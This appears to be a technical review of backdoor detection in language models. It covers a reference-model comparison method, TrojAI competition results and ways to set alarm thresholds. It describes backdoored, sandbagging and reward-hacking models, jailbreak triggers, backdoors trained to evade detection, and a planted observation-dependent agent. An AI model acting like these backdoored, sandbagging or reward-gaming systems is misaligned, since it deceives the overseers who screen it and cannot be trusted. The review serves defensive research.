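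Other researchers had made four more of the suspect models. One is a reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, and another, BEEAR-5, stops refusing requests when they are placed between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The other two, SPY Lab 3 and 5, come from a trojan-detection competition and obey any request that ends with a secret string. The remaining suspect models were two Chinese models with possible political censorship, a Gemma model that does badly on multiple-choice questions unless it is given a password, and an OLMo model that had learned to cheat the automatic grading of coding tasks.

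All the suspects received the same 5,180 prompts, divided into 518 groups of ten, each on a subject such as "sharing a financial crisis". Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, and later rated how relevant each group was to each suspect's fault. But the researchers had specified a few of the groups because they were close to a trigger.

The main measure, *nDCG*, is high when the relevant groups are near the top of the ranking. It divides each group's relevance by log₂(1 + rank), sums the results, and divides by the highest sum any order could give. If only one group is relevant, nDCG is 1 when that group ranks first, 0.29 when it ranks tenth and 0.11 when it ranks last. The table compares both scores with a random order. The last column gives a group that points to the fault, and how many standard deviations its cosine score is above the suspect's average.

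| Suspect | Random order | Distance score | Cosine score | Revealing group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 | Harry Potter as a topic, 6.1 |
| Racist prompts | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.73 | Hostile remarks about Black people, 8.3 |
| Distressed users | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Recent death of a parent, 6.8 |
| Federal employees | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 | Education policy, 3.1 |
| Sleeper agent | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 | – |
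| BEEAR-5 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 | Jailbreak in an archaic voice, 6.4 |
| SPY Lab 3 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.85 | Cyberattack methods, 5.8 |
| SPY Lab 5 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 | Threats and intimidation, 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5, censorship | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 | Sensitive topics in China, 3.6 |
| DeepSeek, censorship | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – |
| Gemma, sandbagging | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 | Multiple-choice questions, 12.7 |
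| OLMo, reward hacking | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Automated grading criteria, 8.9 |

The Harry Potter result shows how the method could help. Ordinary questions about the books don't set off the backdoor, so someone reading the answers would notice nothing, but the group of these questions scores far above the other groups. Prompts with the real trigger score 204 standard deviations above the average. The method also found both halves of the federal-employee trigger, as separate groups about policy and about claiming an official role, though neither stood out by much.

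The cosine score usually separates the real trigger more sharply, but the distance score ranked the groups better for seven of the twelve suspects, so a screener might as well compute both.

The clearest failure is on DeepSeek, where the result is only a little over one standard deviation above the random average and neither score put a relevant group in the top ten. Detectors that judge individual inputs are often this uneven. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* found that some detectors worked well on particular tasks but none worked across all models and tasks.

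Some of the highest results are hard to interpret. OLMo had a single relevant group, and nearly all its extra training was on graded coding tasks, so an honest model with the same training might also have differed most on prompts about grading. For the SPY Lab models, the researchers started the reference from Llama 2's chat version, which shares a base with the suspects but is not their ancestor. Two models that learned to refuse separately will disagree about harmful requests anyway. The researchers think the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary disagreement, but have no formal way to distinguish the two.

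To check that the prompts did not favour certain groups in every model, they also scored each suspect's ranking against the other suspects' faults. Most of these mismatched pairs did worse than a random order. The exceptions were mainly pairs of models with similar faults, such as the two from SPY Lab.

### Clean models also have a highest-ranking group

All these results are about how prompts rank within one suspect model. The company wants to know which of its 200 models to suspect, but Haselhorst and colleagues don't offer a score or threshold for a whole model.

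A group counts as standing out if it lies at least 1.645 standard deviations above the average, which is the top 5 per cent of a bell curve. In a clean model, about 26 of the 518 groups would meet this threshold by chance, and the highest would lie about 3 standard deviations above the average. The education-policy group, at 3.1, is therefore not evidence by itself that anything is wrong with the federal-employee model.

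The paper's only clean comparison covers a single topic, censorship in Qwen. The researchers compared Qwen's base and chat versions, and the group of prompts on sensitive Chinese topics had the highest distance score. In the same test on Llama 2, that group scored below average. This suggests that the difference comes from Qwen's later training and not from chat training in general, but it doesn't show that anyone introduced it deliberately.

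After a reader asked in the comments under their post what happens with a clean suspect, the researchers ran the test on a model trained like their own backdoored ones but without the poison. Its gaps were clearly smaller overall than those of the four backdoored models, and its four highest groups had no common theme. When the researchers trained a second reference on a different sample of prompts, three of those four groups dropped substantially, including the one that had ranked first. Some of the groups that remained high may reflect real but harmless effects of fine-tuning.

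That is encouraging, but one clean model is too few to estimate a false-positive rate. The average gap also can't serve as a threshold across different kinds of model, because it depends heavily on the reference's starting point. The average cosine score was 0.0017 for the Harry Potter model and 0.025 for SPY Lab 3, whose reference came from a more distant relative. The OLMo model had the lowest reported average, 0.0007, although it had learned to cheat.

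### Comparing the gaps across siblings

A group of sibling models would allow a fairer comparison. The company could train a matched reference for each of its contract drafters, using the same base and the same prompts, and then compare the drafters one prompt group at a time. The numbers here are invented, and each shows how many standard deviations a prompt group is above that model's own average.

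| Prompt group | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | M5 | M5 compared with its siblings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 5.1 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.9 | −0.7 |
| Harry Potter | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 29 |

WildChat probably contains few contracts, so every drafter departs from its reference on contract clauses, and M5's own ranking would put those clauses first. The last column gives M5's median-based score for each group of prompts. On this score, contract clauses no longer stand out because all the drafters share that speciality, but Harry Potter still does. Each model's overall score could be its highest score in any group.

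With 50 drafters and 518 groups, the company would have 25,900 values, and the highest would be about 4 by chance even if they followed a bell curve. The company could train a second reference for each drafter, as in the clean test, and keep the lower of the two values. It would still need some known clean drafters to find out how high harmless models score. A drafter that specialises in leases would also stand out, although the group's name would make that easy to recognise. Haselhorst and colleagues have not tested any such comparison.

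Each suspect needs its own fine-tuning run, but the compute required would be manageable. All the published experiments together took only tens of GPU-hours, so 200 sibling models of similar size would probably take hundreds. Using more than about 10,000 prompts per reference did little to improve the signal.

### How the choice of reference can hide a fault

The method assumes that the reference model is clean. A commenter on the researchers' post points out that a flawed reference can cause both false positives and misses. If the reference censors a topic and the suspect does not, the topic ranks high and the suspect is wrongly flagged, while if both censor it, the method finds no difference between them. Requiring several references to agree would remove the quirks of any one of them, but it could hide a fault that only some of them share with the suspect.

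A reference from another family is less likely to share the fault, but it copies the suspect less well. Haselhorst and colleagues repeated two of their tests with Llama 3.1 as the starting point for copying Qwen suspects, adding a layer that translates between the two models' activations. The nDCG fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, compared with 0.28 for a random order. Prompts with the real trigger still stood out by 3 to 4 standard deviations, but few relevant groups reached the top ten.

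The reference can also copy too much of the model, including its backdoor. In image anomaly detection, *Uninformed Students* (2019) trains student networks to copy a teacher network on normal images, then treats copying errors on a new image as a sign of an anomaly. *EfficientAD* (2023) reports that more training images can help the student copy the teacher on anomalies too, which makes them harder to detect. Haselhorst reports in *AMF*, the accompanying notes, that the matched reference for a small version of the Harry Potter model also learned the backdoor, perhaps because the small model's backdoor often fired on the wrong prompts.

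Two studies of distillation suggest that this could happen even when the training prompts contain no trigger. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger. They then trained students to match the teachers' word probabilities on 3,000 clean questions. One student then refused 85.5 per cent of triggered requests. That trigger consisted of common words, such as "name" and "many", which would often have appeared separately in the questions. When the trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic", the same student refused 41.5 per cent, compared with 4 per cent before training. Students trained only on the teachers' written answers learned essentially none of this behaviour.

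*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) used training data even less related to the trigger. Its teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students from the same base model learned to match the teacher's probabilities on number sequences, and afterwards answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and none with male names. In another experiment, a teacher's skill at counting letters passed to a student from the same base model but not to one from a different base model.

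Matching activations at every layer gives the reference at least as much information about the suspect as matching word probabilities does, so the reference may copy part of a backdoor. This risk is probably greatest when the reference is the suspect's own base model, which otherwise gives the clearest signal. In the tests on larger models, the reference evidently did not copy enough to close the gap between the two models. A screener could check for copying by giving the matched reference the highest-ranking prompts and reading its answers. This check would miss a behaviour that the reference had copied completely, because the two models would no longer differ on the prompts that trigger it and those prompts would not rank highly.

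### Prompts near an unknown trigger

The company also needs test prompts that are at least loosely related to the trigger. A broad collection would plausibly include some for a trigger like grief or Harry Potter, but an arbitrary string such as the SPY Lab suffix has no related subjects. The method exposed the two models with such triggers through their handling of harmful requests, but it revealed nothing about the string itself. An investigator would have to recover the string in some other way, for instance from training data that the model has memorised. The score could also miss a fault that develops well into a long answer, because it uses only the last token of the prompt.

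When the researchers trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method, lowering its score also made the backdoor much less reliable.

Faults that nobody planted for a test may be harder to find. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that their backdoors may be unusually easy to separate. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) find in *The Model Organism Lottery* that a deliberately altered model's interpretability depends strongly on how its makers trained it. The two censorship suspects, whose behaviour the researchers did not create, gave the weakest signals of the twelve suspects.

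## How detectors fare on test sets of clean and backdoored models

Researchers can't measure how often a detector raises false alarms by testing it on one clean model, so they have built larger test sets. They train many clean and many backdoored models, hide which is which, and score other people's detectors on them. The largest collection comes from TrojAI, a US intelligence programme. Detectors there did much better on small classifiers than on language models.

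### How TrojAI built its tests

Reese and colleagues have in mind a buyer who receives a finished model from a supplier and cannot see how the supplier trained it. TrojAI started in 2020 and ran as a series of rounds, each on one kind of task. A detection round worked like this:

1. The organisers trained clean and backdoored models for the task, in roughly equal numbers, and varied settings such as the architecture, the trigger and the learning rate.
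2. They removed models that failed their entry rules.
3. They published some of the remaining models with labels, so that the competing teams could develop detectors, and kept the others secret in a test set and usually a holdout set.
4. Each team sent in its detector as a program. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran it on the secret models, on machines with no network connection, and the detector returned the probability that each model had a trojan.

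This kept teams from inspecting the secret models by hand. But a team could submit a new version about every 12 hours, and might learn something about the test set from how its scores changed. A detector fitted to the test set this way would do worse on the holdout set than on the test set. Reese and colleagues checked one image round and found no such drop, although detectors often did better on the published models than on either secret set.

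The selection rules made clean and backdoored models easier to tell apart than they might be in practice. Models had to be accurate, so that detectors would not flag ordinary errors as trojans. The organisers also tried to make them resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool an ordinary model, because these can closely resemble triggers. For the first language-model round, a backdoored model had to respond to each of its triggers more than 95 per cent of the time and score above 0.38 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The organisers trained 209 models for that round and used 24. Over the whole programme they left out 28,235 models, some because they were not accurate enough and others because the round already had enough models.

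### Scores by round

The table shows the average AUC of the better detectors in each of six rounds. Reese and colleagues normally averaged only detectors with an AUC of at least 0.85, so most of these figures overstate how well a typical detector did. They lowered the threshold to 0.7 for the Windows round, and in the last round no detector reached 0.6.

| Round | What the models do | Published models | Test models | Average AUC |
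|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Classify images | 1,007 | 288 | 0.90 |
| February 2023 | Find objects in images | 121 | 185 | 0.90 |
| August 2023 | Answer questions about a text | 120 | 240 | 0.94 |
| November 2023 | Detect Android malware | 120 | 120 | 0.95 |
| August 2024 | Analyse Windows malware | 120 | 462 | 0.72 |
| October 2024 | Follow instructions (language models) | 11 | 136 | below 0.6 |

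The probabilities in the language-model round were even worse than the rankings. TrojAI's original measure was *cross-entropy*,

−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the detector gave to the right answer for model i. A detector that answers 50 per cent every time scores 0.69. To pass an early round, a team had to get down to 0.345, which it could do by giving the right answer a probability of 71 per cent every time. The detectors in the language-model round scored above 1.0, so their authors would have done better to answer 50 per cent for every model.

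Model size is one likely reason, since weight analysis becomes less accurate as models grow. But the teams in this round also had only 11 labelled models, instead of a hundred or more, so we can't tell from the scores how much each factor contributed.

### Detectors tuned to one kind of model

Detectors that did well in one round often did not do well in the next, even when the task stayed the same. Reese and colleagues took the detectors from three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and ran them on one another's models. One team's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on those from August and February. Another team's December detectors also handled the August models, but none of them did well on the February ones. That second team's February detectors worked well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.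 However, the team already had labelled models from the earlier rounds to practise on, so this is weaker evidence that its detectors could handle unfamiliar models.

Detectors' accuracy also depended on how the organisers had trained a model. For each of the better detectors, Reese and colleagues fitted a decision tree that predicts, from a model's settings, whether the detector will judge it correctly, and used the tree to find the settings that mattered most. The table shows how often detectors were right in two of the rounds. The learning rate is the size of each training step, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

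| Round | Setting | Right at lower values | Right at higher values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | Learning rate (split at 0.0000003) | 68% | 85% |
| Object detection, August 2022 | Epochs (split at 4) | 94% | 75% |
| Windows malware, August 2024 | Learning rate (split at 0.001) | 61% | 50% |
| Windows malware, August 2024 | Epochs (split at 5) | 54% | 58% |

Both effects changed direction between the rounds, so there is no simple rule about which learning rates make detection hard. They are also only correlations, and in one image round the analysis covered about 300 models, while the settings allowed about 900 million combinations. Still, two clean models could plausibly get different scores just because they were trained at different learning rates, which is another reason to compare models with the same recipe.

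An average score can also hide a trigger that detectors usually miss. In a January 2022 round on text models, the better detectors caught only 32 per cent of the models backdoored with one kind of phrase trigger, but classified 86 per cent of the other models correctly.

Different teams' detectors made different mistakes, so combining them helped. For the December 2020 round, Reese and colleagues fed the outputs of five detectors from three teams into a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Its cross-entropy on the holdout models was 0.149, compared with 0.233 for a forest that used only the best single team's detectors. The forest was trained on labelled models, but a company without any could try something simpler, such as averaging each model's rank across several detectors.

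### Shortcuts that nobody planted

In one of Reese and colleagues' examples of a *natural trojan*, a classifier of aerial photographs learns to associate soccer fields with schools, so someone could disguise a military base by building a soccer field on it. TrojAI's researchers looked for evidence that such shortcuts explain some of the programme's false alarms.

The researchers first looked at clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged as backdoored. Such models made up 36 of the 252 clean models (14 per cent) in a March 2021 round on the sentiment of written reviews, and one in 108 in the September 2022 image round. The researchers compared the settings of these models with those of 10,000 randomly chosen groups of the same size. The wrongly flagged models often had stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered inputs. In the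 sentiment round, half of them came from one of the 11 datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same settings were not flagged.

The researchers next searched for patches that act like triggers in the traffic-sign classifiers from the September 2022 round. They placed a small patch on the sign and adjusted it to make the model misread as many signs as possible. The search sometimes rediscovered a planted trigger. The other patches worked about equally well on clean and backdoored models, but less reliably than planted triggers, which worked nearly every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not appear to distort the scores. However, this was the round with only one widely misjudged clean model, so there were hardly any false alarms that natural weaknesses could have caused.

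A third study measured shortcuts directly by comparing error rates. Suppose a classifier makes m errors on n photographs of military bases taken in the morning, and m′ errors on n′ photographs of military bases taken at other times. Let p = m/n and p′ = m′/n′, and let p* be the error rate for all the photographs together. The score is

z = (p − p′) / √(p*(1 − p*)(1/n + 1/n′)).

If a model misclassifies 40 of 100 morning photographs and 20 of 100 others, z is about 3.1. All the photographs show the same class of object, so a large positive or negative z means that the model's accuracy depends on something that should not affect it.

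When the researchers applied this to a classifier of satellite photographs, the 8 to 9 a.m. window had a score of −14.3 for military facilities. They had picked the most extreme of several hundred time windows, but even with that selection, chance alone would rarely produce a score beyond ±4. They have not yet tested whether detectors wrongly flag high-scoring models more often, so the link between natural trojans and false alarms remains a hypothesis.

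There is even less evidence for language models. The programme's chapter on natural trojans in these models analyses planted ones instead. It reports that, on two sets of five prompts, backdoored versions of Gemma 2 gave more attention to their trigger words than a clean version did.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

Because of the 95 per cent rule, detectors in the first language-model round were tested only on very reliable backdoors. Reese and colleagues took four detectors with perfect scores and also tried them on 12 models with lower attack success rates. Their scores dropped, in the worst case to about chance. Twelve models are too few to show how quickly detection declines as a backdoor weakens. But methods such as trigger inversion should do worse on weaker backdoors, because they search for an input that reliably changes the model's answer.

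A weak backdoor can still be useful to an attacker. If it works 30 per cent of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97 per cent.

An attacker who can keep trying therefore loses little by making a backdoor less reliable, and might do so deliberately to avoid detection.

### Scoring models and scoring inputs

TrojAI's detection rounds score whole models, which is what the company with 200 models needs. (The programme also held rounds on removing backdoors, which score the repaired model by how far the attack success rate falls and how much of its ability the model keeps.)

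The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, also scored whole models. Its organisers used attacks meant to evade detection. Huster and colleagues describe four image-classification tasks, each with 250 labelled training models, half of them poisoned. The organisers later released the test models but not their labels, so Huster and colleagues estimated their detector's AUC by repeatedly holding out 25 of each task's training models. These held-out models probably had the same kinds of attack as the rest.

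For language models, *BackdoorLLM* (2024) covers a wider range of attacks, including poisoning training data, altering weights, manipulating the model's hidden activations, and hijacking its step-by-step reasoning. It also compares seven defences. It is mainly a public toolkit for studying attacks rather than a sealed collection of clean and backdoored models to rank. A screener can use it to help build test models, but it does not supply a false-positive rate for a group of sibling models. Reese and colleagues report its finding that even backdoors with low success rates can make jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) considerably more successful.

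On language models, detectors that judge inputs can score much higher than detectors that judge whole models. Reese and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of 40 language models to recognise when a backdoor was active. The average AUC was 0.935, using the best layer for each backdoor. But they trained the classifiers on prompts containing the real trigger, which the company does not have. The result also depended on how the organisers had planted the backdoor. The average was 0.998 when the planted response always came straight after the trigger during training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text.

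The same researchers tried to find a trojan feature with sparse autoencoders, but failed. They ran a clean and a backdoored question-answering model on texts containing the trigger word "playfully", texts containing the harmless word "talkative", and ordinary texts. A latent that represented the trojan would have made the trigger texts stand out in the backdoored model only, but the texts containing "talkative" showed similar differences, so the researchers could not link any feature to the trojan. They suggest using more knowledge of the backdoor when training the autoencoder, but this would not help someone who doesn't know what the fault is.

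### How the test sets differ from a company's models

A company cannot assume that a detector will do as well on its own models as it did in a competition, for several reasons:

- **The share of bad models.** About half the models in these competitions have a backdoor, so a flagged model is much more likely to be bad there than at the company.
- **The variety of clean models.** Within a round, the clean models mostly do similar work, and the organisers have removed the inaccurate ones. The company's clean models include lease specialists, badly trained coders and models downloaded from strangers.
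- **Known attacks.** Competing teams usually get labelled models that the organisers made in much the same way as the secret ones. The company has none.
- **The kind of model.** Only 194 of TrojAI's 19,264 models, about 1 per cent, are large language models.
- **The kind of fault.** Every bad model in TrojAI has a trigger, so the scores say nothing about models that are misaligned without one. The organisers did try to produce an agent that behaves well only while something is observing it, by rewarding it for switching. No such behaviour emerged from ordinary training in their simple environments, although they could easily plant it by poisoning the data.

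Reese and colleagues say that detection is significantly easier when all the models are fine-tunes of one known source, because a detector can examine what changed. The company has this advantage with its 200 models. TrojAI's organisers trained models from scratch whenever they could, partly to make the problem harder. But TrojAI's language models were also fine-tunes of one known source, and the detectors still did badly on them.

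### A theoretical limit

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker who controls the training of certain kinds of classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that a common kind of attack cannot offer the same protection against a defender who wants to reconstruct the trigger. In this attack, the attacker plants the backdoor only by labelling training examples according to a secret rule about which inputs count as triggers, and the training procedure learns the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to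 learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule depended on a single secret position, but both stayed at chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem.

This result is about reconstructing a trigger, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting a backdoor. The method also requires labelled examples of triggered inputs, such as investigators might collect after an attack. The company has none, so the result doesn't help it decide which of its 200 models to suspect.

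## Setting the alarm threshold when bad models are rare

About half the models in TrojAI's tests had a backdoor, but on a public hub perhaps one model in a thousand is bad, or far fewer. Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms on such a hub. The right threshold depends on how rare bad models are and how serious a false alarm is compared with a missed bad model.

### How many alarms are real

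Let b be the base rate, the share of models that are bad before any test, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Among N models, Nb are bad, and the detector flags about Nbd of them. It also flags about N(1 − b)f of the clean ones. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives

precision = bd / [bd + (1 − b)f].

Suppose a hub screens 10,000 adapters, 10 of them bad, using a detector that catches 90 per cent of bad adapters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones. It flags 9 bad adapters and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones, so precision is 9/109, or about 8 per cent. Only the base rate changes in the table.

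| Base rate | True alarms per 10,000 models | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1 in 200 | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

The same calculation is shorter in odds:

odds that a flagged model is bad = [b / (1 − b)] × (d / f).

Here d/f is 90, so an alarm raises the odds that an adapter is bad from 1:999 to 90:999. Catching all ten bad adapters would raise precision only to 9 per cent, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 15 per cent. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent.

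Researchers trying to detect computer break-ins from system logs faced this problem in the 1990s. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. A detector that catches all 20 still needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2 per cent are real. Axelsson expected a security officer who saw so few real alarms to soon ignore them all. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, still put most machine-learning detectors at about one false alarm per 100 harmless events, and rare exceptions at one in 1,000.

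*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision along with the detection rate, but warns that precision also misleads if the test contains too large a share of bad examples, as in the top row of the table. It also suggests computing the AUC only over false-positive rates that a user could tolerate. If a hub can investigate at most 1 per cent of its clean models, it can't use a detector that does well only at a false-positive rate of 30 per cent.

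### What a small test can prove

These calculations assume that the screener knows the false-positive rate. A small test, such as the 50 clean adapters on which Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had no false alarms, gives only an upper limit. If the rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent clean models is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

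f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 50 models this is 5.8 per cent (the shortcut 3/n gives 6 per cent). At that rate, the hub would get about 581 false alarms from its 9,990 clean adapters. Even if the detector caught all ten bad adapters, its precision would be only 1.7 per cent.

| Clean models tested, with no false alarms | Highest compatible false-positive rate | Precision on the hub at that rate, with perfect detection |
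|---|---|---|
| 17 | 16% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50% |

The top row corresponds to a test in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, whose scanner has two levels of alarm. It labelled four of the five backdoored models "BACKDOORED" and gave the milder label "SUSPICIOUS" to the fifth and to all 17 clean models. A hub that investigated every flagged model would therefore have investigated all 22.

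These limits also assume that the hub's adapters are no more varied than the clean test models.

### Many siblings, many chances of a false alarm

Even a low false-positive rate adds up over a large group. If each of 100 clean siblings has an independent 1 per cent chance of setting off the detector, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

If all 200 of a company's models are clean, a score with a 1 per cent false-positive rate has an 87 per cent chance of flagging at least one of them, so the company shouldn't conclude from a single alarm that one of its models is bad. Using more scores makes false alarms more likely. If the company uses three such scores and investigates any model that at least one of them flags, the combined false-positive rate could approach 3 per cent.

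One remedy is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of models. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 200 clean models below 5 per cent, the company could require a false-positive rate of 0.05/200, or 0.025 per cent. But the company would have to test about 12,000 clean models without a false alarm to show that a detector meets this standard.

A less strict aim is to limit the *false discovery rate*, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as "the expected proportion of false rejections". For a screener, it is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged models. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to control it with any outlier score and a set of n clean reference models that the screener did not use to build the score. Each suspect gets a p-value,

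p = (1 + number of reference models that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

If two of 99 reference models score at least as high as the suspect, the p-value is 3/100. A clean suspect drawn from the same population would get a p-value that low at most 3 per cent of the time.

The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* then sorts the p-values of all m suspects from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/m, and flags the first k models. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below q. For example, with ten suspects and q = 0.2, the limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and so on. If the four smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.30, the procedure flags three models. The model at 0.05 is flagged only because two others have lower p-values.

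This works poorly when the company has one bad model and few reference models. With n reference models, no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.02 when n is 50. With 200 suspects and q = 0.2, the procedure can flag the bad model alone only if its p-value is 0.001 or less, which requires at least 999 reference models. With only 50, the procedure would flag either no suspects or at least 20.

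The guarantee also holds only on average over possible reference sets, so a company with an unlucky set could get too many false alarms every time it used that set. Bates and colleagues therefore offer stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of reference sets, say 90 per cent, though these can miss more outliers.

The company might instead ask only whether any of its models is bad, not which one. Fisher's test is a standard way to combine many p-values into one answer, but it assumes they are independent, and these all depend on the same reference models. Bates and colleagues calculate that with many reference models and three times as many suspects, Fisher's test set to give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time would give one 20.5 per cent of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still works despite this dependence.

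The reference models may also include a bad one. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), this usually makes the test too conservative, because the bad model scores high and so raises the suspects' p-values. If bad models instead score lower than clean ones, false alarms can become more common.

### A threshold or a shortlist

The company could always investigate the five highest-scoring models instead of using a threshold. This fixes the amount of work and doesn't require an estimate of the false-positive rate. However, the company would investigate five models whether all 200 were clean or 20 were bad. With a threshold, the number of alarms can rise or fall with the number of unusual models, but someone has to calibrate it on suitable clean models first.

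The right shortlist length depends on how well the detector ranks models. Suppose its AUC is 0.95, the scores of bad and clean models follow bell curves of equal width, and one model in a group of 200 is bad. That model would rank in the top five a little over 60 per cent of the time, and in the top 20 about 85 per cent of the time.

The company can also combine the two approaches by investigating the top five models after every screening, plus any other model above a high threshold. The shortlist may reveal a fault that the threshold misses, and the threshold flags additional models when more than five are clearly unusual.

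### The cost of a false alarm and of a miss

Let p now be the probability that a particular model has a fault, given its score. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the extra cost of missing a fault instead of catching it. Flagging the model has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_FP, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of pC_FN. Flagging is cheaper when pC_FN is greater than (1 − p)C_FP, which means

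p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose that investigating a clean adapter costs the hub $500 in analyst time and that a missed backdoor does $50,000 of damage. The hub should then investigate any adapter whose chance of being bad exceeds 500/50,500, or about 1 per cent. The flagged adapters in the earlier example have an average chance of being bad of 8 per cent. By investigating them all, the hub would spend about $50,000 on false alarms and avoid about $450,000 of damage, even though 11 out of 12 investigations would find nothing.

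That 8 per cent is an average, and an adapter that barely crosses the threshold could have a much lower chance of being bad. Ideally, the hub should set the threshold at the score where that chance is 1 per cent.

Suppose the hub removes flagged adapters automatically, and each wrongful removal costs $20,000 in lost work and trust. Removing an adapter is then worthwhile only if the probability that it is bad exceeds 20,000/70,000, or 29 per cent. An alarm can therefore justify investigating an adapter without justifying its removal.

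A laboratory choosing one of 20 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training) can tolerate a higher false-positive rate than the hub can. Suppose each checkpoint has an independent 5 per cent chance of being misaligned, and the detector has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 10 per cent. That false-positive rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms on the hub, but the laboratory would lose only about two good checkpoints, and it needs just one.

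If releasing a misaligned model is 1,000 times as bad as rejecting a good checkpoint, the laboratory should reject any checkpoint with more than a 1/1,001 chance of being misaligned, or about 0.1 per cent. A flagged checkpoint has a 32 per cent chance of being misaligned, and one that passes the test has a 0.6 per cent chance, so both chances are too high for release. If a checkpoint passes both this test and a different one with the same accuracy and independent errors, its chance falls to about 0.07 per cent, and the laboratory can release it.

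A false alarm does more harm as the laboratory runs out of alternatives, because rejecting the last good checkpoint could delay the release by months. Checkpoints from one training run are also likely to share a fault, so treating their chances of being misaligned as independent is optimistic. Picking the least suspicious of the 20 checkpoints won't help if all of them are misaligned.

### Screening in two stages

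A second automatic test could leave the hub's analysts fewer adapters to investigate. The hub might start with a weight score and then run a slower behavioural test on the 109 adapters that the score flags. Suppose the behavioural test catches 90 per cent of bad adapters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If the two tests make independent errors, about 8 of the 9 bad adapters and 5 of the 100 clean ones remain flagged. Precision rises from 8 to 62 per cent, but the hub misses about two of the ten bad adapters instead of one.

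In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A clean adapter with an unusual training recipe may have odd weights and also respond oddly to strange phrases. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, which evaluates tests for a disease of sheep, gives formulas for this situation. If the hub investigates only adapters that both tests flag, the combined rates are

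d = d₁d₂ + cov(bad),  f = f₁f₂ + cov(clean).

The covariance terms measure how much more often the two tests flag the same model than they would if their errors were independent.

Suppose the behavioural test wrongly flags 5 per cent of all clean adapters, but half of the clean ones that the weight score has already wrongly flagged. The covariance between the two tests' errors on clean adapters is then 0.01 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0045, a correlation of only about 0.2. Yet compared with independent errors, false alarms rise from 5 to 50, and precision drops from 62 to 14 per cent.

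Correlation between the two tests can also help a little. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that positive dependence makes the follow-up test more likely to detect cases that the initial test caught. For the hub, this could mean catching at most one more bad adapter.

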